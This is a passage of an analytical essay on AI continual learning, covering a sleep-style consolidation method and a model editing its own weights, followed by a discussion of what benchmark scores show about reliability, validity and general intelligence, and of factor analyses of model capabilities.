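Here x_t is the input at step t, y_t is the output, and each MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary network layers. MLP_1 updates its weights most often and MLP_k least often. The fast blocks serve as short-term memory and the slow ones as long-term memory.

Each update of a fast block can erase what it held. The sleep method therefore runs a consolidation stage just before the update:

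1. The model calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't use them yet.
2. It activates a small set of unused weights in the next slower block.
3. It trains only those weights, until the updated model reproduces the behaviour of the model before the update. The training text comes from the model itself.
4. It applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary weights for reuse.

If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the model consolidates ten times before the slower block changes. Old knowledge is fairly safe during the training in step 3 because the weights that store it stay fixed.

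In the second stage, dreaming, the model writes its own training data about what it has recently learned, bringing in randomly chosen parts of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. It selects the most promising samples, trains a separate copy of itself on each, and receives a reward for any sample that improves the copy's score on a task. Someone therefore has to supply a task with a score. Office work seldom comes with one, which is Greenblatt's point about judging one's own work.

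In the translation test, the version with the most consolidation stages did almost as well after studying both languages in sequence as after studying only one. Behrouz and colleagues also tested whether models could answer questions about passages they had studied but that were no longer in their input. The table includes SEAL, an earlier method in which a model generates its own training text.

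| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep, both stages | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain on this test depends on dreaming, and the lead over SEAL is only two or three points. The translation result is better evidence for consolidation because that experiment didn't use dreaming.

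After Google publicised the work on October 27, 2026, Search Engine Journal pointed out that the new facts in the experiments came from documents rather than conversations with users. Google did not say how much computing a night's sleep takes or give any plans to use the method in a product, and no outside group had replicated the results. If the model's full size is fixed in advance, as the paper suggests for practical reasons, the model could also run out of unused weights after learning for long enough.

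### A model that edits its own weights

In the November 2026 preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues let a model change its weights without any training procedure. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights, its graded answers on practice maths problems and a programming workspace. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to test an edit, then submit or withdraw it.

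In one session the model noticed that about 80% of its answers hit the length limit, although 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal states during finished and unfinished answers and found a direction along which they differed. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two weight matrices:

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

W is a weight matrix and u is the direction, written as a unit vector. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later series of sessions, which added a check on reserved problems before each submission, the best edit raised accuracy to 63.8%. That edit made the same change to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers ran out of space afterwards. The model seems mainly to have got better at finishing its answers, which is useful but isn't new mathematical knowledge.

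Fan and colleagues say that accuracy "only rises" over the first eight of these sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted one in the other three, with gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, the first too small to be statistically significant. But every session started from the original weights, so the 6.6 points do not include the earlier 4.0. If the sessions were independent, three different gains would appear in rising order by chance one time in six. The results therefore don't show that one improvement makes the next one possible.

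The model also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten part of one layer with noise. The copy solved no problems before the repair and 33.0% after it, while the intact model solved 58.5%. The undamaged model did the reasoning and edited the copy, so the repair is closer to surgery than to an injured animal recovering, which is Fan and colleagues' comparison. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or added random noise that ruined them. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication by November 26.

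Still, unlike what a model learns in context, the edit lasts after the session ends and adds no computation to later answers. Fan and colleagues argue that a model could keep improving this way for as long as it is in use. To test that, they would have to start each session from the last successful edit and check that the model kept its other skills.

### Five systems and three senses

The table compares the five systems on three senses of continual learning: retention, Abel and colleagues' never-ending sense, and on-the-job learning. For the never-ending sense, the basis here is the set of all possible weight settings, so a system qualifies only if its weights never stop changing.

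| System | Retention: keeps old skills while adding new ones | Never-ending: weights never settle | On the job: improves at work like an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a long context | Partly. Trained skills are safe, but lessons in the context can interfere | No | Only until the context fills or the session ends |
| Model that keeps notes | Partly. Facts last, skills only as far as text can convey them | No | Partly, best in jobs that consist of text |
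| Periodic retraining by the developer | Yes, if the old data are mixed in | Only if the developer counts as part of the system | Mostly no, closer with automatic retraining on a client's feedback |
| Sleep method | Yes, in tests on small models | Intended, but not shown over a long life | Not tested |
| Weight editing from the original weights | Not shown, since edits do not build on each other | Not shown | Partly. It corrects a fault once |

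A different basis would change the middle column. Suppose the basis consisted of ways of answering that ignore everything earlier in the conversation. A frozen model would then switch among them whenever its context changed, and the first two systems could count as learning continually for as long as they kept switching. People who find it obvious that chatbots do or don't learn continually may just be assuming different bases.

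### The prediction for 2026

By late November 2026, Douglas's prediction looked unlikely to come true in the sense Patel cares about. None of the five systems has been shown to work beside someone for six months and learn the job as well as a human colleague would. "Satisfying" is vague, and someone who wanted only less forgetting could cite the sleep method, but that is a research result on small models.

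Amodei's milder claim has held up better, because several quite different approaches made some progress within about a year. Patel had expected a "broken early version" of continual learning well before anything that learns like a person, and automatic retraining services and one-off weight edits fit that description fairly well.

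## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Suppose somebody hears that a model solved 41 of the 50 school algebra problems and concludes that it is close to general intelligence. That conclusion rests on four inferences:

1. From the score to reliable performance on these items. The model would solve the same 41 problems if it took the test again.
2. From these items to the kind of task they sample. It would solve about 82% of other school algebra problems too.
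3. From the kind of task to a capacity. It solves them by reasoning about quantities, which is what the test's makers wanted to measure.
4. From the capacity to general intelligence. A system that can reason like this can also do, or learn to do, most other things.

Each inference from a benchmark score needs its own evidence. The score also measures the model together with its harness, the software that sets its tools and memory, so the same model may score differently with a different harness.

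### Getting it right every time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong a minute later. Testers have several ways to count such answers. The usual one, pass@1, is the share of correct answers on a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

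pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt scores 94% on pass@4, which requires at least one of four attempts to be correct, and 6% on pass^4, which requires all four to be correct. Pass@4 is useful for finding out whether a model can do a task at all, while pass^4 is more relevant to deciding whether it can run something like a payroll unattended.

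On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark based on this difference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture, and in another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts.

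The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and they reached 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. When all sixteen attempts had to succeed, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to September's GPT-6 Astra, had the best result, with 97.8% of single attempts right.

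The fall from 100% to 92.4% looks alarming partly because a model has to get all sixteen attempts right. If attempts were independent, even a model that made one error in 200 would do this only about 92% of the time (0.995^16). Astra made about one error in 45. Independent errors at that rate would have left only 70% of families free of mistakes (0.978^16), but Astra's errors were clustered, so they affected fewer families.

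Two models can have the same accuracy on a single attempt but make mistakes in different numbers of question families. Suppose each model answers 100 families of sixteen questions and gets 2% of the 1,600 answers wrong. The first model's errors are independent, so they affect about 28 families and leave 72 without a mistake. The second model's 32 errors all fall in eight families, four in each, so 92 families have no mistakes.

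Astra is more like the second model. In families where it got any of the sixteen answers wrong, it got between four and five wrong on average. So it was almost perfect on most families and wrong more than a quarter of the time on a few. It got at least one answer right in every family, so it was unreliable on those few rather than incapable.

What a buyer can predict from the score depends on whether a model's errors are spread evenly or clustered in certain kinds of task. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates compound, so a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time could still fail most long jobs. At an error rate of 3%, a model would fail most jobs of 23 steps or more if its errors were independent, but if they cluster, the failure rate depends on the job. Visual errors, such as losing track of a path in an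 image or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text and symbols. A model might therefore complete hundreds of steps of paperwork but fail a much shorter job that involves reading diagrams.

Clustering also determines whether asking again helps. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, Luna and Sol, three times each on cases that required finding the cause of a fault. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, the stronger model. But the share solved on some runs and not others was 32–36% for Luna and 7–8% for Sol, so Sol's advantage was mainly consistency. Single runs with Luna were a poor basis for comparing methods. One method scored 62%, 69% and 76% on its three runs, while another scored between 66% and 71%, so either could score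 higher in a single-run comparison.

People are inconsistent too. Faisal reports that the human raters for Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models, even though a seed question stayed in the exam only if at least three of four raters got it right. People also tend to repeat their errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people answered the same everyday reasoning questions twice, and getting one wrong the first time raised the likelihood of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.84. The exam shows that the models are less reliable than their single-attempt scores suggest, but showing that they are less reliable than people would require giving people sixteen attempts too.

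### From the questions to the kind of question

A model that is perfectly reliable on the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam may still fail other easy questions, because the prompts are not a random sample of such questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if the failure would look absurd to an onlooker. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but Astra would probably score higher than 97.8% on easy questions not selected for difficulty.

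Even a random sample leaves uncertainty. If the 50 algebra problems were a random sample of all school algebra, a score of 82% would be compatible with a true success rate from about 69% to 90%. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks it reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Their review is the broadest check of how researchers build tests for language models. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445. Pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so small differences between the review's percentages mean little. The sample also leaves out benchmarks published after 2024.

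According to the review, 27.0% of benchmarks took at least some of their items from whatever data were easy to get, while 17.1% used at least some random sampling. Items chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME problems wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues say language models struggled with.

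A different problem, contamination, occurs when a model's training data include the test items. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new algebra problems, but it saw 40% of the test's problems in training and remembers the answers. It will get those right, along with 60% of the rest, for a total of 76%. The marking is correct and the model would get the same score if tested again, but the score overstates its success on new problems by 16 percentage points.

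*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of contamination across widely used benchmarks and says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Language models drafted most of the text and people checked it, so it is more useful for understanding the problem than for judging its size. Reusing old test items makes contamination more likely because they have had more time to get into training data. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier ones.

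The usual remedy is to keep questions secret. Google DeepMind has published only 112 of its 544 prompts. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, also has a private set. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably learned something specific to the public ones. In the algebra example, the model would score 76% on the public problems and 60% on the private ones. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* describes how the makers also removed questions whose answers were easy to look up. They looked for questions that a model got right with a search engine and wrong without one, then checked those by hand. Sarma and colleagues also recommend tests that get new questions every month or generate them as the model answers.

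Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents a developer from training a model on them, but not on thousands of similar ones. A model trained this way may be good at that kind of task, so its score can be accurate. But the score no longer shows how well the model learns because, as Chollet argues, enough training data can produce high skill even in a system that generalizes poorly.

Keeping the questions secret also doesn't prevent shortcuts. A model takes a shortcut when it gets the right answers by using some feature of the test that other tasks of the same kind lack. Suppose the solution to every equation in the algebra test is a whole number from 1 to 10. A program could try all ten numbers in each equation and get a perfect score without doing any algebra. It would do just as well on a private set by the same writers. Adding an equation whose solution is 7.3 would reveal the shortcut,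 because the program would fail to solve it.

Testers can look for shortcuts by changing details that shouldn't matter. Bean and colleagues recommend giving language models the same question in several wordings, which exams for people rarely do, because small changes in wording can affect the models' answers. The variations in Humanity's First Exam have the same purpose. But failing a variation doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found similar inconsistencies in people and language models when two questions differed only in context or framing.

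### What the test is supposed to measure

The program that tries ten numbers would reliably pass new tests by the same writers, but it can't do algebra. The test therefore lacks construct validity as a measure of algebra.

Low scores can also be misleading. GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, is meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning", but its scoring rule requires the final answer to match the key exactly. A model that reasons perfectly could still be marked wrong for the format of its answer. In the review, 21.1% of benchmarks required specific output formats that can themselves be difficult for models. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately, or allowing retries, to find out which skill is missing.

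One way to avoid the problem is to define the construct by the test. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He presented this as a starting point, a narrow definition to use "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". Critics often treat it as an admission of defeat, and the newsletter Notes from the Circus says that he "conceded the whole game". Boring said psychologists could extend the definition by comparing people's test scores with their performance at other things. Any correlation would be a discovery about what the tests measured.

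Boring defines intelligence as the capacity to do well on an intelligence test, so a high score shows high intelligence by definition. But the score is not evidence of any other ability until somebody checks that the two are related. The definition also rules out counterexamples. Boring mentions competent army surgeons who had scored low, and explains that they must have gained their competence relatively late. That may be true, but under his definition, no number of good surgeons with low scores could have shown that the tests measured intelligence badly. A company can likewise define "reasoning" as the score on its reasoning benchmark, which is harmless unless its advertising uses the word in the ordinary sense.

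Boring also relied on the facts that people got similar scores when they repeated a test and kept roughly the same ranking on a different one. Researchers have to establish both facts again for machines, which is why Mitchell distrusts machines' scores on exams written for people.

Several kinds of evidence can support construct validity. For a benchmark meant to measure planning, researchers could check:

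- Content validity: whether the items cover the important parts of planning, including what to do when a plan fails.
- Convergent validity: whether models that do well also do well on other tests of planning.
- Discriminant validity: whether the scores differ from those on, say, a vocabulary test. If they don't, the benchmark may be measuring vocabulary.
- Predictive validity: whether the scores predict how well models plan real projects.

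Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to. In the review, 78.2% of papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even a suggestion that a benchmark's design better captured what users wanted. About a third compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. A benchmark without such evidence may still measure the right thing, but its users have to trust that it does.

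Dhar and colleagues examined the predictive validity of Chollet's ARC-AGI tests and found that models with higher scores on the first two versions did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena, which is based on human preferences between models' answers. They conclude that intelligence benchmarks do not predict what people care about. This conclusion is only partly convincing, because if ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a system works out unfamiliar puzzles, there is no strong reason to expect chat users to prefer the models that score highest on it. The finding is a bigger problem for anyone who uses an ARC-AGI score to advertise a model as generally useful.

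The gap is widest for benchmarks presented as general. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticise treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards flexible, general AI. They argue this framing has problems of construct validity. For example, a benchmark of labelled photographs is a finite collection that particular people put together. It can show how well a model labels photographs of that sort. Calling the result "vision" requires a reason to think the photographs represent everything else people do with their eyes, and calling it general ability requires much more.

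A bigger and more varied benchmark would not fully solve this, because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from. Lists of occupations do exist, so a tester can sample paid work the way pollsters sample voters.

### From one capacity to general intelligence

Even if a test measures the capacity it is supposed to measure, a high score may not be enough to show AGI. Scale AI, which helped make Humanity's Last Exam, says a high score on it would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest" AGI or the ability to do research independently. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) attribute this gap to the difference between closed and open worlds. Benchmarks usually have well-specified tasks, while people often have to act on partial information, with conflicting goals and unclear rules. They call benchmark performance probably necessary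 but insufficient evidence of AGI.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a pass should change someone's mind. Let G mean that a system is general, in whatever sense the tester has stated:

P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) × P(G) / [ P(pass | G) × P(G) + P(pass | not G) × P(not G) ]

P(G) is the probability that the system is general before anyone sees the result, and P(G | pass) is the probability after it passes. The other terms are the pass rates of general and non-general systems. In the table's invented example, 100 of 1,000 systems are general, so P(G) is 10%, and general systems pass 95% of the time. The table compares a test that few non-general systems pass with one that half of them pass.

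| | 5% of non-general systems pass | 50% of non-general systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| General systems that pass | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Non-general systems that pass | 45 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Probability that a system is general if it passes | 95/140, or 68% | 95/545, or 17% |
| Probability that a system is general if it fails | 5/860, or 0.6% | 5/455, or 1.1% |

The general systems do equally well on both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the non-general systems. When half of the non-general systems pass, most passing systems are not general, and a pass raises the probability that a system is general only from 10% to 17%.

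On the same test, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. General systems pass 1.9 times as often as others, so a pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by 1.9. They fail only a tenth as often, so a failure divides those odds by ten, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 1%. Similarly, passing an eye test hardly shows that someone can drive well, but failing one is a good reason not to let them drive.

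This works only if generally intelligent systems would pass. Humans are the obvious systems to check, and the raters' average of 90.8% suggests many people would miss at least one of sixteen answers in some family of Humanity's First Exam. A blind person could not do the 316 prompts that include an image, but that doesn't make them less intelligent. So Astra's failures are weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence, although they are a good reason not to let it count stock unsupervised.

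The pass rate of non-general systems is harder to estimate, and it tends to rise over time. Few narrow systems may be able to pass a new benchmark, but once a good score brings publicity, developers train their systems for it, and the test can move from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one. Testers can check for this by trying to build a narrow program that passes. If they succeed, a pass is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it seemed.

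### Does this only move the goalposts?

Many people think critics of AI change their tests whenever a machine passes one, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* puts the case well. People treated chess as a test of thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered less. Hardly anyone paid attention when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 by convincing judges in text conversations that it was human. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss an ability as mechanical once machines have it, so that they can keep seeing humans as special. The author's friend suggests judging today's systems by the standards of 1995, when most people would have called them humanlike or even superhuman.

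Hofstadter may be right about people's motives, but there is also good reason to drop a test when a system that lacks general intelligence can pass it. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that only a system with broad intelligence could beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did it and could do nothing else. People who then trusted chess less as a test had not changed what they meant by intelligence, just as a doctor who stops relying on a blood test because it is often positive in healthy patients has not redefined the disease.

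People in 1995 would have had the same problem. The only fluent speakers they knew were human, so they would have assumed that a machine that could discuss science could also count coffee mugs. They would have been right to be impressed by what the machine could do, but wrong to infer from it that the machine had the rest of a human's abilities.

The accusation is fair against someone who said that only general intelligence could pass a test and then treats a pass as no evidence at all. Passing a test that half of non-general systems also pass should still raise the probability that a system is general from 10% to 17%. If the system passed ten such tests, and the results were independent for general and non-general systems alike, the probability would rise from 10% to more than 98%. A critic who still isn't persuaded has to show that the tests are not independent. It may well be, for example,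 that they all consist of questions with short answers, so one narrow skill is enough to pass all ten.

Companies also have reasons to change what counts as AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology have depended on whether OpenAI has declared AGI, and leaked documents reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan think such a threshold may encourage the companies to postpone a declaration or be vague about what their systems can do. Scientific American reports that under an October 2025 agreement, a panel of independent experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI. The panel could avoid much of the argument by publishing its definition, tests and pass marks before it sees any results.

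## Whether test scores reflect one general ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests seem to have little in common. For example, people with large vocabularies are, on average, better at arithmetic and visual puzzles. The best argument for trusting a single benchmark is that AI models may follow the same pattern. If they do, a high score on one demanding test is also evidence about how a model would do on tests that nobody has run, so a tester doesn't need to sample every kind of task.

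There is good evidence that people's test scores reflect one general ability. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, psychologists have found this evidence in many sets of tests, populations and cultures. Overall scores from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, so they rank people almost identically. These scores also help predict education, job performance and health.

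### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that mental tests correlate because they all draw on one ability, which he called g, for general intelligence. In the simplest version of his theory, a person's score on a test has two parts:

score = λ × g + s

Here g is the person's general ability, λ (lambda) is the test's loading, meaning how strongly the score depends on g, and s is the part of the score specific to that test. If we measure everything in standard deviations, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The table shows four invented tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

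| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

People who score one standard deviation above average on vocabulary will, on average, score 0.56 standard deviations above average on arithmetic.

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of factors that could have produced the correlations. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the tests that captures the largest share of the variation in scores. That share is about 57% in this table, but would be 25% if the four tests were unrelated. In human studies it is typically 40–60%.

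### Thomson's overlapping abilities

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same pattern could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small abilities that vary independently and by equal amounts, and each test adds up a random selection of them. Vocabulary uses 6,400, arithmetic 4,900, puzzles 3,600 and memory 2,500. By chance, vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 6,400 × 4,900 / 10,000, or 3,136. Their correlation is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

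3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

The other five correlations also match the table. But only about 280 of the 10,000 abilities contribute to all four tests, and none of them matters more than the rest.

We therefore can't tell from the table whether Spearman or Thomson was right. Another explanation is mutualism, a later theory that separate abilities help one another develop. Supporters of Thomson's theory or mutualism accept g as a summary of test scores but deny that it causes them. Similarly, a pupil's average mark summarizes her results but doesn't cause them.

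The difference matters for machines because developers can choose which abilities to build into a model. If Spearman's account held for machines, a developer who improved g would improve performance on every test. On Thomson's account, a developer could build a model with only the 6,400 abilities that the vocabulary test uses. It would get a perfect vocabulary score but lack about 36% of the abilities needed for arithmetic.

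### What factor analysis finds in AI models

Factor analysis needs many test-takers, so researchers couldn't use it on language models until there were enough capable ones. Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied it to them in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and found three factors. With a much larger sample, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). A single factor did not fit their data well, so they added a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores showed "achievement" rather than intelligence, because they found little sign of reasoning independent of accumulated knowledge.

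*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes how, in 2024, Ruan and colleagues used the main components of models' scores to predict other results, including how well models carried out tasks as agents. By then, researchers were using the components to predict performance as well as describe it.

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for a second dimension in benchmark scores. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large general dimension and a much smaller second one. Models that scored high on the second dimension were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, made by Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". This dimension was only borderline significant,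 but it fitted Anthropic's known focus on coding.

Zhu (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones.

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
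| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | General factor: 65.6% of variance |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Drawn from a pool of 39 | First component: about half of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% of variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | First component: 90% of variance |
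| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of a model separately | 12 | First component: 79.4% of variance |

These percentages are hard to compare because the studies used different methods, and a narrow set of tests usually produces a larger first component than a varied one. Epoch's tests included video, computer use and a factory-building game, while the five tests behind the 90% figure covered only general knowledge, maths, science and coding. The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu mentions another team that found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Still, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the first component is usually at least as large as it is in people.

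*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that this general factor hides specialisation. After removing it, the paper found that scores on two tests of difficult maths and science still rose together, as did scores on a test of school arithmetic and a test of coding. Correlations between these two pairs of tests were strongly negative, but some of that follows from the calculation. Removing the factor is close to subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders then add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one test has to go with low ones elsewhere. If the remainders vary by the same amount on each test, their average correlation must be about −0.25, and the paper reports −0.24. The grouping may be real, but 19 models are too few to say much about it.

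### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the general dimension into a single number for each model. Models are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks. Early models score near zero on today's hardest benchmarks, and today's models get almost everything right on the early ones. The index therefore relies on models tested on several benchmarks to compare those tested on different ones, much as a school can compare two classes that sat different exams if some pupils sat both.

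Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with C equal to D has an expected score of 50%.
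- α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Epoch AI fits C, D and α to all the observed scores together. Only relative positions matter, so Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch's *Methodology* illustrates the slope α with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
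|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Solving the formula for ECI gives an estimated ECI of about 152 for a score of 80% on ARC-AGI alone, and about 163 for the same score on WeirdML alone. A model that scored 80% on both would get an ECI in between, and from that ECI the formula would predict a score above 80% on ARC-AGI and below 80% on WeirdML.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture a model's abilities. Their predictions for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The number also depends on how testers group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight.

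Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how the choice of benchmarks affects a model's standing. A model might have an ECI of 160 on maths benchmarks but only 155 overall. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 to make a separate cyber index. Someone who used the general index to judge a model's hacking ability would rely almost entirely on correlations with other skills.

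### From a population to one system

All these results describe how scores vary across a population of models, and a strong correlation across the population may be little help in choosing between two of them. Suppose two models from 2023 score 20 and 30 on maths and 30 and 20 on coding, and two from 2026 score 80 and 90 on maths and 90 and 80 on coding. Across all four, the correlation between maths and coding scores is 0.95. But within each year, the model that is better at maths is worse at coding, so a buyer who used maths scores to pick the better coding model from 2026 would pick the wrong one.

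The real data contain some of this effect. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on the general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that removing the time trend reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%. Zhu's adjustment reduced the general factor's share of the variation that tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error included no reduction. The scores of models of similar age therefore still seem to share a general dimension, though probably a weaker one.

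The correlations may also come from model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the number of weights in a model explained 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. This doesn't rule out a general ability, because a larger network may be better at many things for one underlying reason. But a company that can afford a larger network can usually also afford more training data for each separate skill, which would produce the same correlation.

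The population of models also differs from a sample of people in ways that could create a general factor. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train many of them on overlapping collections of internet text, and know which benchmarks their customers will look at. If every company works on maths, coding and science at once, scores in all three will rise together even if progress in one doesn't improve the others.

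Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths, so Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, although training on one skill might still improve others.

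Researchers could investigate by giving models an unusual test that no developer had prepared for and seeing whether the scores followed the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make exceptions to the pattern seem more common than they are.

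A developer can make one model an exception to this pattern by training it for a single test. In Spearman's formula, this training raises s for that test but does not change g. Suppose a model of average ability is trained to score two standard deviations above average on the vocabulary test. An examiner using the correlation of 0.56 would expect its arithmetic score to be 1.12 standard deviations above average, but its actual score would still be average. One such model among hundreds would hardly change the correlation, so the general factor would look as strong as before.

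### Strange intelligence

Some philosophers reject ranking minds on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A single score therefore depends on how the examiner weights the tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any reasonable set of weights, another is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

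They call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. One of their examples is the IQ test, on which language models can score above the human average. A high score on an IQ test or another exam written for people does not necessarily mean that a machine has the wider abilities the score would suggest in a person.

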